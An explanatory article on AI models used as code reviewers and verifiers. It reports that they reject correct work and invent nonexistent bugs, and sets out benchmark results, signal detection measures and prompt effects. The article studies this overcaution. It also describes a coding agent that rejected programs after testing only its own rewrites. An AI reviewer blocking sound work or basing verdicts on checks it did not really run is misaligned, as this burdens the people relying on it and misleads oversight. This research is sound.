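# False positives and overcriticism in language models used as critics and reviewers

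## What counts as a false positive when a model reviews work?

Language models now review much of the work that people once checked by themselves, including software changes, mathematical proofs, student essays, scientific papers, and the answers of other language models. A critic is a model that reads work and writes down what is wrong with it. A verifier is a model that returns a verdict (accept or reject) or a score, with or without reasons. Both can err by passing flawed work or by raising a false alarm, which is a criticism or rejection of correct work.

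*HalluJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting invented review comments, gives an example in Java. A programmer changes a piece of web code so that it no longer waits for a user's record to load, and adds an error response in case loading fails. The model reviewing the change warns that it "looks vulnerable to SQL injection", an attack that inserts database commands through user input, and recommends the standard remedy. But the change contains no database query, and the code already passed the user's ID to the same kind of call before the edit. These few lines don't prove that the code behind the call is safe, but they give no grounds for the warning. The programmer still has to read that other code to dismiss it.

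### Four failures under one name

The clearest false positive is when a model rejects correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models programming tasks with solutions known to be correct, and asked whether each solution met its requirement. All five models rejected many of the solutions. In some cases the model cited a constraint that the task never stated, and in others it cited a crash that would not occur.

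A verdict can also be right while part of the criticism is false. Suppose a program has one real bug, and a critic rejects it with a list of four defects, three of which do not exist. Each of those three is a spurious error report, a specific claim of a nonexistent defect, which some papers call a hallucinated bug. A test that scores only verdicts would give this critic a perfect score. Jin and Chen measured something close to this. When models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations got the visible symptom right more than 90% of the time, but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Some mismatches misdescribe a real bug rather than invent one. In one of Jin and Chen's examples, a digit-counting loop stops at the wrong number, and the model quotes the faulty stopping condition but describes the problem as missing logic.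 Catching errors of this sort takes meta-verification, a second check of whether the problems named in a critique exist and justify its verdict.

A nitpick is a correct but trivial complaint that does not help the person who receives it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) describes how CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, puts the header "Nitpick" on some of its comments and "Potential issue" on others. Accurate labels make nitpicks easier to skip. But if a model rejects correct work because of a nitpick, the rejection is a false positive, even if the complaint is accurate. Jin and Chen found models rejecting correct programs as slow or hard to read when the task asked for neither speed nor style.

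Finally, a critic can point to something real and give it too much weight. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) give an example from CriticGPT, a critic they trained at OpenAI. The code under review should open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and it checks that the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT correctly identifies that a path in a neighbouring directory with a similar name would also pass. It then objects that the code opens files only for reading, and warns that this could create vulnerabilities. That description of the code is accurate, but the warning is out of proportion, as McAleese and colleagues themselves note.

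These distinctions matter for scoring critiques. McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim is better than one that makes two minor quibbles and no errors. They could not settle this with a single score, so they had people rate invented problems and nitpicks separately.

A comment can be correct even if its recipient rejects it. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified the reasons developers rejected CodeRabbit comments. False positives were the most common reason, at 43.3%, but developers also rejected comments because the design was a deliberate trade-off, they preferred their own approach, or the comment was redundant or out of scope. Counting every ignored comment as a false positive therefore gives a figure that is much too high.

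Overcriticism is the tendency of a critic or verifier to reject work or find fault with it more often than the work warrants. A single false alarm is poor evidence of this tendency, since any judge who decides under uncertainty will raise a few.

### The four outcomes and their rival names

For verdicts on whole items, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects or flags it | Reviewer accepts it |
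|---|---|---|
| **The work is flawed** | Hit | Miss |
| **The work is correct** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Papers disagree about which of these to call a false positive, and a reader who does not notice will interpret some results as their opposite. A critic looks for flaws, so in the critic's convention a "positive" is a reported flaw and a false positive is a complaint about sound work. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* uses the term this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that audit other models' recommendations, likewise treats rejection as the positive. A verifier looks for correct work, so in the verifier's convention a "positive" is an acceptance, a false positive is the acceptance of flawed work, and a false negative is the rejection of correct work. Jin and Chen follow this convention, as do *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and *Before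 the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which both deal with verifiers that supply the reward during model training.

Jin and Chen's results show how misleading it can be to confuse the two conventions. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's false-positive rate fell to zero when they asked it to explain its verdicts. A reader using the critic's convention would conclude that GPT-4o had stopped raising false alarms, but it was rejecting more than half of the correct programs. The terms "false-accept rate" and "false-reject rate", used in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), are harder to misread. So is "false alarm", if it refers only to rejecting or criticizing correct work.

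Using the table also requires knowing which work is correct, and that depends on the standard. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a right answer reached through faulty steps is correct if only the answer counts, but incorrect if the reasoning counts too. An objection to such a solution is therefore a false positive by the first standard and a true positive by the second. Jin and Chen concede a related weakness in their data. Their reference solutions may follow one of several reasonable readings of a loosely worded task, so some rejections they count as errors may be defensible.

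### Rates, base rates and what to count

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags or rejects. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that it catches, and the miss rate is the share of flawed items that it passes. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports, which is the same as the hit rate for verdicts on whole items.

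Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are flawed. Suppose a critic catches 90% of flawed items, flags 10% of correct ones, and reviews 1,000 items. If 500 are flawed, it flags 450 flawed items and 50 correct ones, for a precision of 90%. If only 50 are flawed, it flags 45 flawed items and 95 correct ones, and precision falls to about 32%.

| Flawed items in 1,000 | Flawed items caught | Correct items flagged | Precision |
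|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | about 8% |

The critic is equally good in every row. Only the work has changed. In general, with base rate b, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

When one item in a hundred is flawed, the critic would have to cut its false positive rate a hundredfold, to about one in a thousand correct items, to get back to 90% precision.

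Precision on a benchmark does not carry over to other settings. Jin and Chen pair every correct program with a buggy one, and Chen and colleagues also use equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations. This balance is sensible for measuring both error rates, but a team whose submissions are mostly sound should expect far lower precision from the same model.

The false positive rate also depends on whether one counts reviews or individual comments. Linux kernel developers have argued over Sashiko, a language model that reviews patches (proposed code changes). According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton, who wanted to make its reviews mandatory for memory-management code, cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this figure was per review and that the rate per comment was worse. A review with one real bug and three invented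 ones can count as a success when counting by review, though its precision per comment is 25%. Counting by review can also make a fairly accurate critic look bad if one false comment counts against the whole review. If each comment has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, about two thirds of five-comment reviews will contain at least one false comment.

Separate comments have no obvious false-alarm rate, because nobody can count the false comments a critic didn't make. Measuring recall per comment requires a list of the real problems, which is hard to get for natural work. McAleese and colleagues partly solved this by paying contractors to plant bugs in code and then checking whether critics mentioned them.

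### Sensitivity and criterion

A critic or verifier that rejects more work than another may be better at detecting flaws, or it may require less evidence to reject work. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that the judge forms some amount of evidence that each item is flawed, and rejects the item if that amount exceeds a threshold. The amounts follow a bell curve for correct work and another bell curve, with a higher average, for flawed work, and the two curves overlap.

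Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. If rejection is the "yes" response, a c of zero is neutral, and a more negative c means the judge is more inclined to reject.

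A hypothetical even-handed judge with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d' of about 2.6 and a c of 0. A harsh judge with 99% hits and 60% false alarms has a d' of about 2.1 and a c of about −1.3. The harsh judge catches more flaws but is worse at telling flawed work from correct work. If the even-handed judge lowered its threshold enough to catch 99% of flaws, it would reject about 41% of correct work. The other 19 percentage points of the harsh judge's false-alarm rate come from poorer discrimination.

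That comparison assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses a version of the theory that lets the widths differ. If the evidence for flawed work were spread about one and a half times as widely as the evidence for correct work, a single judge could produce both pairs of rates by using two different thresholds. Accept-or-reject verdicts at one setting cannot rule this out. Confidence ratings help because each level of confidence acts as another threshold.

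Chen and colleagues found something close to the harsh judge in practice. They had five models audit restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's stated criteria. When a recommendation came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its choice, the auditors' false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, while their hit rate went from 99% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the auditors had become more suspicious, not because they had lost ability. Their c moved from −0.94 to −1.59, while d' did not fall (it went from 2.42 to 2.66). The exact value of 2.66 deserves little weight because it depends on a standard correction, which Chen and colleagues apply because a hit rate of 100% would otherwise make d' infinite.

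In signal detection terms, too, the meaning of a false positive depends on which verdict counts as the "yes". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, treat acceptance as the "yes", so a false alarm in their results is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a lower c means the judge accepts more readily. Treating rejection as the "yes" instead would leave d' unchanged and reverse the sign of c.

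### Why false alarms matter for oversight

Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their output, but McAleese and colleagues expect that even experienced experts will eventually be unable to rate that output reliably. One remedy is to give the human rater a model critic, but a person who needs help finding flaws will often also need help recognizing that a reported flaw is imaginary. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. If a model takes over the auditing, Chen and colleagues note, an overly suspicious one sends correct items back to the people whose workload it should reduce. By their estimate, the extra suspicion that the detailed accounts produced would be worthwhile only if a missed error were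 about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. That estimate assumes that half of the items are flawed. If one in ten were flawed, the ratio would have to be about 135.

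## How often do models reject correct code?

Code is convenient for measuring false alarms because running a program usually shows whether it works. Researchers pair a program that passes its tests with a buggy version and show a model one version at a time. False-alarm rates in these experiments range from under 2% to over 90%. Differences between models, differences between prompts, and incorrect labels all contribute to that range.

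### The original experiment

Jin and Chen took their pairs from three public collections of short Python exercises: 164 from HumanEval, 40 from QuixBugs (a set of algorithms with known defects), and 533 from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). They built many of the buggy MBPP versions by joining the faulty opening of a function to the rest of the correct version.

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. Each saw a written requirement and one program, with no tests and no way to run the code. The shortest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. A longer one also asked for a brief reason. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, for an explanation that referred to particular lines and for a corrected program. None of the prompts told the models to expect faults, which would be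 a separate influence on their answers.

Averaged over the five models, the false-alarm rates were:

| Benchmark | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 34.2% | 46.7% | 55.2% |
| MBPP | 52.9% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| QuixBugs | 38.5% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| Mean | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |

The mean miss rate fell from 11.5% with the shortest prompt to 7.9% with the longest. For every hundred programs of each kind, the longest prompt caught about four more buggy ones and rejected about 19 more correct ones. In signal detection terms, c moved from about −0.5 to −0.8, and d' fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. These estimates are rough because they come from averages over very different models, but they suggest that the longer prompt made the models more likely to reject code and no better at telling good code from bad.

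The averages combine models that responded very differently to the prompts. GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, and 120 when asked for an explanation and a fix. With the same change in prompt, the number of incorrect programs it accepted fell from four to none. Gemini's rejection rate on HumanEval rose only from 26% to 34%. Mistral's fell from 36% to 31% when the prompt asked for a reason, then rose to 49% when it also asked for a fix.

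Llama 3.1 8B was the harshest of the five models, rejecting 92% of correct MBPP programs under the middle prompt. It may be too weak for the task. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which used another set of programming problems, the same model accepted only 10% of correct programs under a strict prompt. Under a balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones. Without Llama, Jin and Chen's mean false-alarm rates would still be about 37% and 55%.

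Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by the main reason given. Nearly half (48.2%) were broad claims that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that the task did not contain. Claims of boundary errors, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", made up 13.2%, and misreadings of the requirement made up 11.7%. Speculation about crashes and complaints about speed or style were less common. Jin and Chen conclude that the models mostly invented functional failures and only occasionally objected to matters of taste.

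A second GPT-4o instance compared GPT-4o's verdicts with its explanations and counted 61 answers in which the two contradicted each other. In 93% of those, GPT-4o rejected the program and then wrote an explanation that read like an approval.

All of this assumes that the programs labelled correct really were correct. Jin and Chen acknowledge the assumption, but they did not test it.

### The replication and its audit

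*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) used the same programs and prompts to test six newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, and the Flash versions of GLM 5.3, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 and MiMo V2.6. It also checked the answer key and found many errors.

The worst problem was in the MBPP tests. Each test defined a function containing three assertions (statements that the program's output equals an expected value), but nothing called it. Any program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 entries labelled correct and 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 26 of the entries labelled correct failed, as did every buggy one.

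The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different exercises. Each correct program appeared about six times on average, so one wrong label could count against a model several times. Eight faulty reference programs accounted for 46 entries. Of the 528 distinct MBPP programs labeled buggy, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts told the models to ignore. Repairing the indentation made 28 of these identical to a reference program with no known defect, so a model that followed its instructions and accepted them was scored as missing a bug.

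Farrag ran the programs against stricter public tests where these existed, removed programs whose labels did not hold up, and added Java translations of the HumanEval exercises. The resulting set has 1,036 programs with what Farrag calls audited labels, of which 424 are labelled correct.

Even these labels contained many errors. Farrag examined all 135 "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected under the longest prompt. Earlier checks had already shown 38 of them to be defective, and the new examination found defects in another 39. In 29 of those 39 cases, a model that rejected the program had named the actual fault, so its rejection had been wrongly counted as a false alarm.

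Many of the newly found defects were in the Java translations, where integers can overflow and remainders of negative numbers behave differently than in Python. Some Python references were also wrong. One MBPP exercise asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, the reference program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Altogether, 79 of the 424 programs labelled correct failed on some valid input. Farrag calls the corrected labels "adjudicated".

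### Newer models or cleaner labels?

Farrag also scored the new models' answers against the original labels, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

| Models and labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, explanation and fix | Misses, verdict only | Misses, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
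| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag's models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

With the same scoring, the newer models raised about a third as many false alarms as the older ones. Cleaner labels cut the remaining rate by about 70%. In percentage points, the change of models matters far more, accounting for 40 of the 55 points between the top and bottom rows under the longest prompt. But testing only the newer models on the original labels would still give a false-alarm rate more than three times too high.

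The newer models also missed fewer bugs, so greater leniency alone doesn't explain why they rejected less correct code. On the original labels, their average verdict-only rates correspond to a d' of about 2.5, compared with 1.4 for the older models. Mislabelled programs can't account for most of the older models' rejections, because Farrag found defects in fewer than one in five of the audited programs labelled correct, while the older models rejected three in five under the longest prompt.

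Each step in the comparison changed more than one thing. Sampling settings, system prompts and the method of accessing the models changed along with the models. The audited results also include the Java programs, which had the highest false-alarm rate of any group. On Python alone, the audited false-alarm rate under the longest prompt was 12.5%.

The adjudicated rates are probably a little too low. Farrag looked most closely at programs that models had rejected, so defects in programs that every model accepted mostly went unnoticed, and those programs still count as correct acceptances. Some of the defects are also debatable. Twenty-nine programs fail only at a numeric limit, and treating them as correct changes the adjudicated rates to 5.0% and 8.7%.

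Despite all of these changes, all six models still rejected more correct programs when the longer prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. On the audited labels, 158 verdicts on correct programs changed from acceptance to rejection and only 22 changed the other way. The longest prompt multiplied false alarms by 1.45 in Jin and Chen's experiment and by a similar factor, 1.37, in Farrag's with the same scoring. The absolute increase was much smaller in Farrag's experiment because the starting rate was lower.

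Models still differ a great deal. On the audited labels and with the longest prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs, while GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Farrag also tested stronger models from two of the same families, and both rejected fewer correct programs. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, compared with 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

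### What the fixes were worth

The longer prompt also gives the programmer a diagnosis and a repair, a benefit that false-alarm rates don't measure. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a buggy program, the proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two strictest test suites. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. Jin and Chen reported much lower figures, 38% to 75%, but they required the explanation to match a category of bug, and a model can identify the right line without using the category's terms.

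Fixes to correct programs were riskier. Of 406 fixes to programs with audited "correct" labels, 17.5% failed the tests or did not run. The rate was 28.9% (35 of 121) for programs in which Farrag had found no defect by the end, though with so few distinct programs the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 44%.

Farrag calculates the results for a team that receives 100 programs, ten of them buggy. At the adjudicated rates, the verdict-only prompt and the longest prompt each catch 9.9 of the ten. The longest prompt rejects 5.3 correct programs, compared with 3.3 for the verdict-only prompt, but it also supplies 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. About 35% of its rejections would be false alarms. A team that uses only the verdicts would get two more false alarms from the longest prompt and no benefit.

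### Running the code

Farrag tested whether models raise fewer false alarms when they can see what the program does, by running the examples printed in each requirement and adding the results to the longest prompt. False alarms fell by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels. On the adjudicated labels they fell by 0.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. These small effects are not very surprising, because a program labelled correct nearly always passes the printed examples, and the models' objections often concerned inputs that the examples did not cover, such as negative numbers or repeated values.

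Farrag also gave the HumanEval programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra with permission to execute Python. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). Judging by the logs, it used its tools poorly. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own rewrite and ran only that, which doesn't test whether the original has the alleged fault. Every review in which it ran commands ended in a rejection. Some of the 26 rejections may have been justified, since this test used the audited labels and not the adjudicated ones.

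Jin and Chen proposed a more systematic use of execution, which they call a fix-guided verification filter. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that another model generates. The filter turns the rejection into an acceptance if the two versions behave identically, or if the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.

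In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter cut the mean false-alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. No model's miss rate rose by more than 2.5 points. The starting rates differ from those in Jin and Chen's main results, by a large margin for some models. For example, Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval under the longest prompt is 36% in one place and 46% in the other.

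The filter had a smaller effect in Farrag's replication. The six models had rejected correct Python programs 195 times, according to the audited labels. The filter reversed 62 of these rejections, which lowered the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. It reversed 39 because the fix and the original gave the same outputs, and 23 because the fix failed where the original did not. The miss rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

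Much of the shortfall again comes from programs wrongly labelled correct. In 82 of the rejections that the filter let stand, the fix and the original program gave different outputs on some generated input. Farrag checked these outputs against the written requirements. The fix's output was right in 57 cases and the original program's in two, so the filter was often correct to let these rejections stand. It reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs with no known defect.

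The filter needs tests, and a team reviewing new code may not have good ones. Farrag found that the examples printed in the requirement worked about as well as the benchmark's hidden tests, leaving a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The filter let more bugs through when the tests checked nothing. The released code never calls the MBPP assertions, and run that way, the filter wrongly accepted 19 buggy programs that the models had rejected, compared with 11 when the assertions ran.

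### Twelve models on hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) is a similar test for Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It has 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules, with labels confirmed by simulation. Of the 114 bugs, 97 are real mistakes by code-writing models, which makes them more natural than the bugs in the Python sets.

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but false-alarm rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Together the models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. Six of the twelve show the range:

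| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

The models' reasons resembled those that Jin and Chen had found. Some models rejected a module for breaking a timing or reset rule that was not in the specification, some objected to legal syntax, and others were wrong about how Verilog works. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected one correct module, with a stated confidence of 98%, on the mistaken grounds that shifting a four-bit number to the left would lose the top bits. In that context, Verilog first widens the number to eight bits, the width of the wire that receives the result.

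Some labels in this study were also wrong. All twelve models rejected one module labeled correct, and Mahmud found that it did not match its specification. Mahmud also excluded six pairs in which the module labeled buggy was logically sound and failed only because of simulator quirks. Those pairs had produced 59 of the original 118 misses. Label errors can therefore make models look too lenient as well as too harsh.

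Mahmud's most useful result for interpreting the Python experiments is that GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4 31B raised fewer false alarms when told to reason before giving a verdict. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason afterwards. When Mahmud reversed the order and told the models to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before deciding, GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%. Its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, so part of the change was a higher threshold for rejecting. Gemma 4 31B's false-alarm rate fell from 38.6% to 15.8%, while its miss rate stayed at 3.5%.

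Changing only the order lowered GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate to 33.3%. Telling it to reason step by step while still giving the verdict first raised the rate slightly, to 61.4%.

Jin and Chen's longest prompt also asked for the verdict first, so their results show what happens when a model has to give a verdict and then justify a rejection. They are poor evidence that reasoning itself makes models harsher. In Mahmud's test, changing the order had little effect on models that already reasoned at length before answering. This may partly explain why longer prompts now add fewer false alarms than they did for older models.

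Asking a model several times did not help. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models and took the majority verdict, but 93% to 94% of the modules got five identical votes. Most of these errors are stable misjudgments, which majority voting cannot remove.

A model can also have a high catch rate because it is harsh, since one that rejects almost everything will reject most of the buggy code too. Mahmud used other models, with human checks, to audit the explanations behind 1,309 correct rejections, and found that 94% identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41% of them.

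*Delulu* (2026) paired valid code completions with versions containing an invented element, such as a package that does not exist. GPT-5.2-Codex, the best of four models, judged both versions correctly in 56% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of error. This score does not separate false alarms from misses. Nobody had yet run the code to confirm the labels, so some apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments.

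### What short functions cannot show

A benchmark function and everything needed to judge it fit on one page. In a real repository, a patch may change a few lines that depend on thousands of others, and the issue it addresses may be described incompletely. Code review also covers security, maintainability and the project's conventions, and it produces comments as well as verdicts. Tests on short functions measure none of this, and field data is needed to show how deployed reviewers perform.

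Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. The models could read the whole repository and run tests. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they rejected 6% to 20% of the correct patches and accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong ones. On short functions, by contrast, models often rejected correct code and rarely accepted wrong code.

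Part of the reversal comes from how Shen and colleagues chose the patches. Every wrong patch had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests and, with a few exceptions, failed only a strengthened set, so these bugs were much harder to spot than planted ones. They also instructed the models to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Some of the misses may not be real mistakes, because a model that checked the labels judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue did not require the behaviour that the failing test examined. The false-alarm figures are also imprecise because there were only 35 correct patches, so a rate of 6% means two patches.

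Three of these studies tested Claude Haiku 5.5. It rejected 1.8% of correct Verilog modules with a verdict-first prompt, 10.8% of the short functions with audited "correct" labels when asked only for a verdict, and 6% to 20% of the correct Django patches. The studies used different labels, prompts and tools, so none of these figures is the model's general false-alarm rate.

The evidence that a model receives can matter more than which model it is. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six older or smaller models patches that a GPT-5.4 agent had written for ten Python repositories. When the models saw only the patch, they accepted almost everything, apparently because a patch does not show what its author left out. Guo and colleagues then added an organized but unchecked summary of the changes, the requirements and possible omissions. With this summary, the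 models rejected between 19% and 75% of the acceptable patches in a test set of 122. Llama 3.1 8B had the 75% rate, although it had accepted all nine patches with real omissions in a smaller trial where it saw only the patch.

When Guo and colleagues supplied the official test results instead, four of the six models rejected no acceptable patches, and the other two rejected 9% and 47%. This effect is much larger than the one Farrag got from execution results, but the official tests also defined which patches were acceptable, so the models were in effect given the answer. Guo and colleagues also built a system that did not use the official tests. It relied on automatic checks, generated tests and a small model for the unresolved cases, and it rejected 66% of acceptable patches.

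Error rates also depend on which agent wrote the code. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge patches from 35 versions of a coding agent on the same 250 software issues. The judges' error rates changed from one version to another, even after Li allowed for task difficulty. Judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. A team that measures its reviewer's error rates on one agent's patches may therefore have to measure them again when it upgrades the agent, even if the reviewer stays the same.

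## Do instructions to look for problems make models invent them?

Most prompts in the code experiments asked an open question, such as whether a program met its requirement. People who use a model as a critic often ask for a list of bugs, violations or weaknesses instead. This implies that some exist, and a model that follows instructions may list some even when there are none. Indirect hints may have a similar effect, since all six of Farrag's models rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

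Asking a model to find faults could lower its threshold for reporting them, which would produce more correct reports as well as more false ones. It could also reduce the model's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell flawed work from sound work. A team may welcome a lower threshold if missed errors have serious consequences, but it gains nothing from lower sensitivity. An experiment can separate the two effects only if models judge both sound and flawed work under the same instructions.

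Some experiments tell models to look for problems only when the work is flawed. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, gave 15 models mathematics problems with planted contradictions and mistakes. An instruction to check for errors raised the share of these flaws that GPT-4o reported from 11% to 57%, and raised o4-mini's share from 4% to 74%. Li and colleagues didn't give the instruction with the sound problems, so their results don't show how many errors the models would have invented in them.

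### Asking for violations or for compliance

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pairing a function that had a known security vulnerability with a safe counterpart. In a neutral prompt, they asked the models to review the code "to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable". In another prompt, they asked the models to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and in another, to identify potential violations of those guidelines.

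Compared with the neutral wording, asking for violations raised recall by 16.1 percentage points on average, and asking about compliance lowered it by 3.5. Shahriar and colleagues comment that the violation wording makes models find vulnerabilities they would otherwise miss. Taken alone, the recall figures look like a good reason to use it. The false alarms on safe code, averaged here from the results for each model, give a different picture:

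| Wording | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.0% | 64.9% |
| Verify compliance | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Identify violations | 85.1% | 84.7% |

The violation wording raised the false alarm rate in all eight models, by about 20 percentage points on average, which is more than it raised recall. The rate rose most in DeepSeek V3.1 (from 28% to 64%) and Qwen3 Coder (from 38% to 75%).

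Some of these false alarms may be reasonable answers to the question, because code can break a guideline without being exploitable. Comparing the two guideline prompts avoids most of this problem. The models flagged 19.6 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions under the violation wording than under the compliance wording, and 18.3 points more of the safe ones. These similar increases are consistent with a shift in criterion, meaning that the models became more willing to flag code whether or not it was vulnerable. However, the models could barely distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones under any wording, so there was little room for that ability to decline. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how the same wording would affect a competent reviewer.

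Shahriar and colleagues also tried adding a sentence about consequences to the neutral prompt. A warning that missed vulnerabilities can lead to a security breach raised false alarms by only about one point. A reminder that correctly identifying safe code prevents unnecessary delays cut both detections and false alarms by about 25 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the warning adds little because models already associate vulnerability detection with the danger of a miss. *Context Over Content* similarly reports that three judge models became more lenient on identical responses when the prompt mentioned what low scores would mean for the model being evaluated.

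A model can flag more vulnerable functions without finding more vulnerabilities. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 flagged only when told that a principal security engineer had written them, a description that made this model more likely to flag code. GPT-5.2 identified the real vulnerability in two cases, was partly right in two, and was wrong in five. For example, one function crashes when a file contains duplicate attribute names, but GPT-5.2 warned that a pointer to a loop variable might become invalid, a problem the code did not have.

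The answer format may have added to the false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues required the verdict before the explanation and limited the explanation to ten words. Mahmud's experiment with hardware code suggests that putting the verdict first raises false alarms in models that don't reason before answering.

### Telling the model that a flaw exists

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the presupposition directly by telling models that the work was flawed. The models had to turn plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Lin and colleagues took 1,800 ordinary questions and made a flawed version of each, for example by adding contradictory conditions or asking for information that the database did not hold. A good model should object to the flawed version and write a query for the original.

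Sixteen models received every question with each of three prompts. The first only asked for SQL. The second said the question might contain errors and asked the model to judge whether it was valid. The third said the question contained flawed premises, which was false for the original questions.

| | No warning | Question may be flawed | Question is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws detected in flawed questions | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% |
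| Original questions judged valid | not asked | 82.6% | 32.1% |
| Original questions given a query | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |

The models' validity verdicts allow a rough signal detection estimate. Under the second prompt, the models called 70% of the flawed questions and 17% of the originals invalid. Under the third, they called 96% and 68% invalid. Across all sixteen models together, sensitivity (d') fell only from about 1.5 to 1.3, while the criterion (c) moved from about 0.2 to −1.1, so nearly all of the change was in the criterion. This is better evidence than the vulnerability experiment because these models could tell the two kinds of question apart reasonably well.

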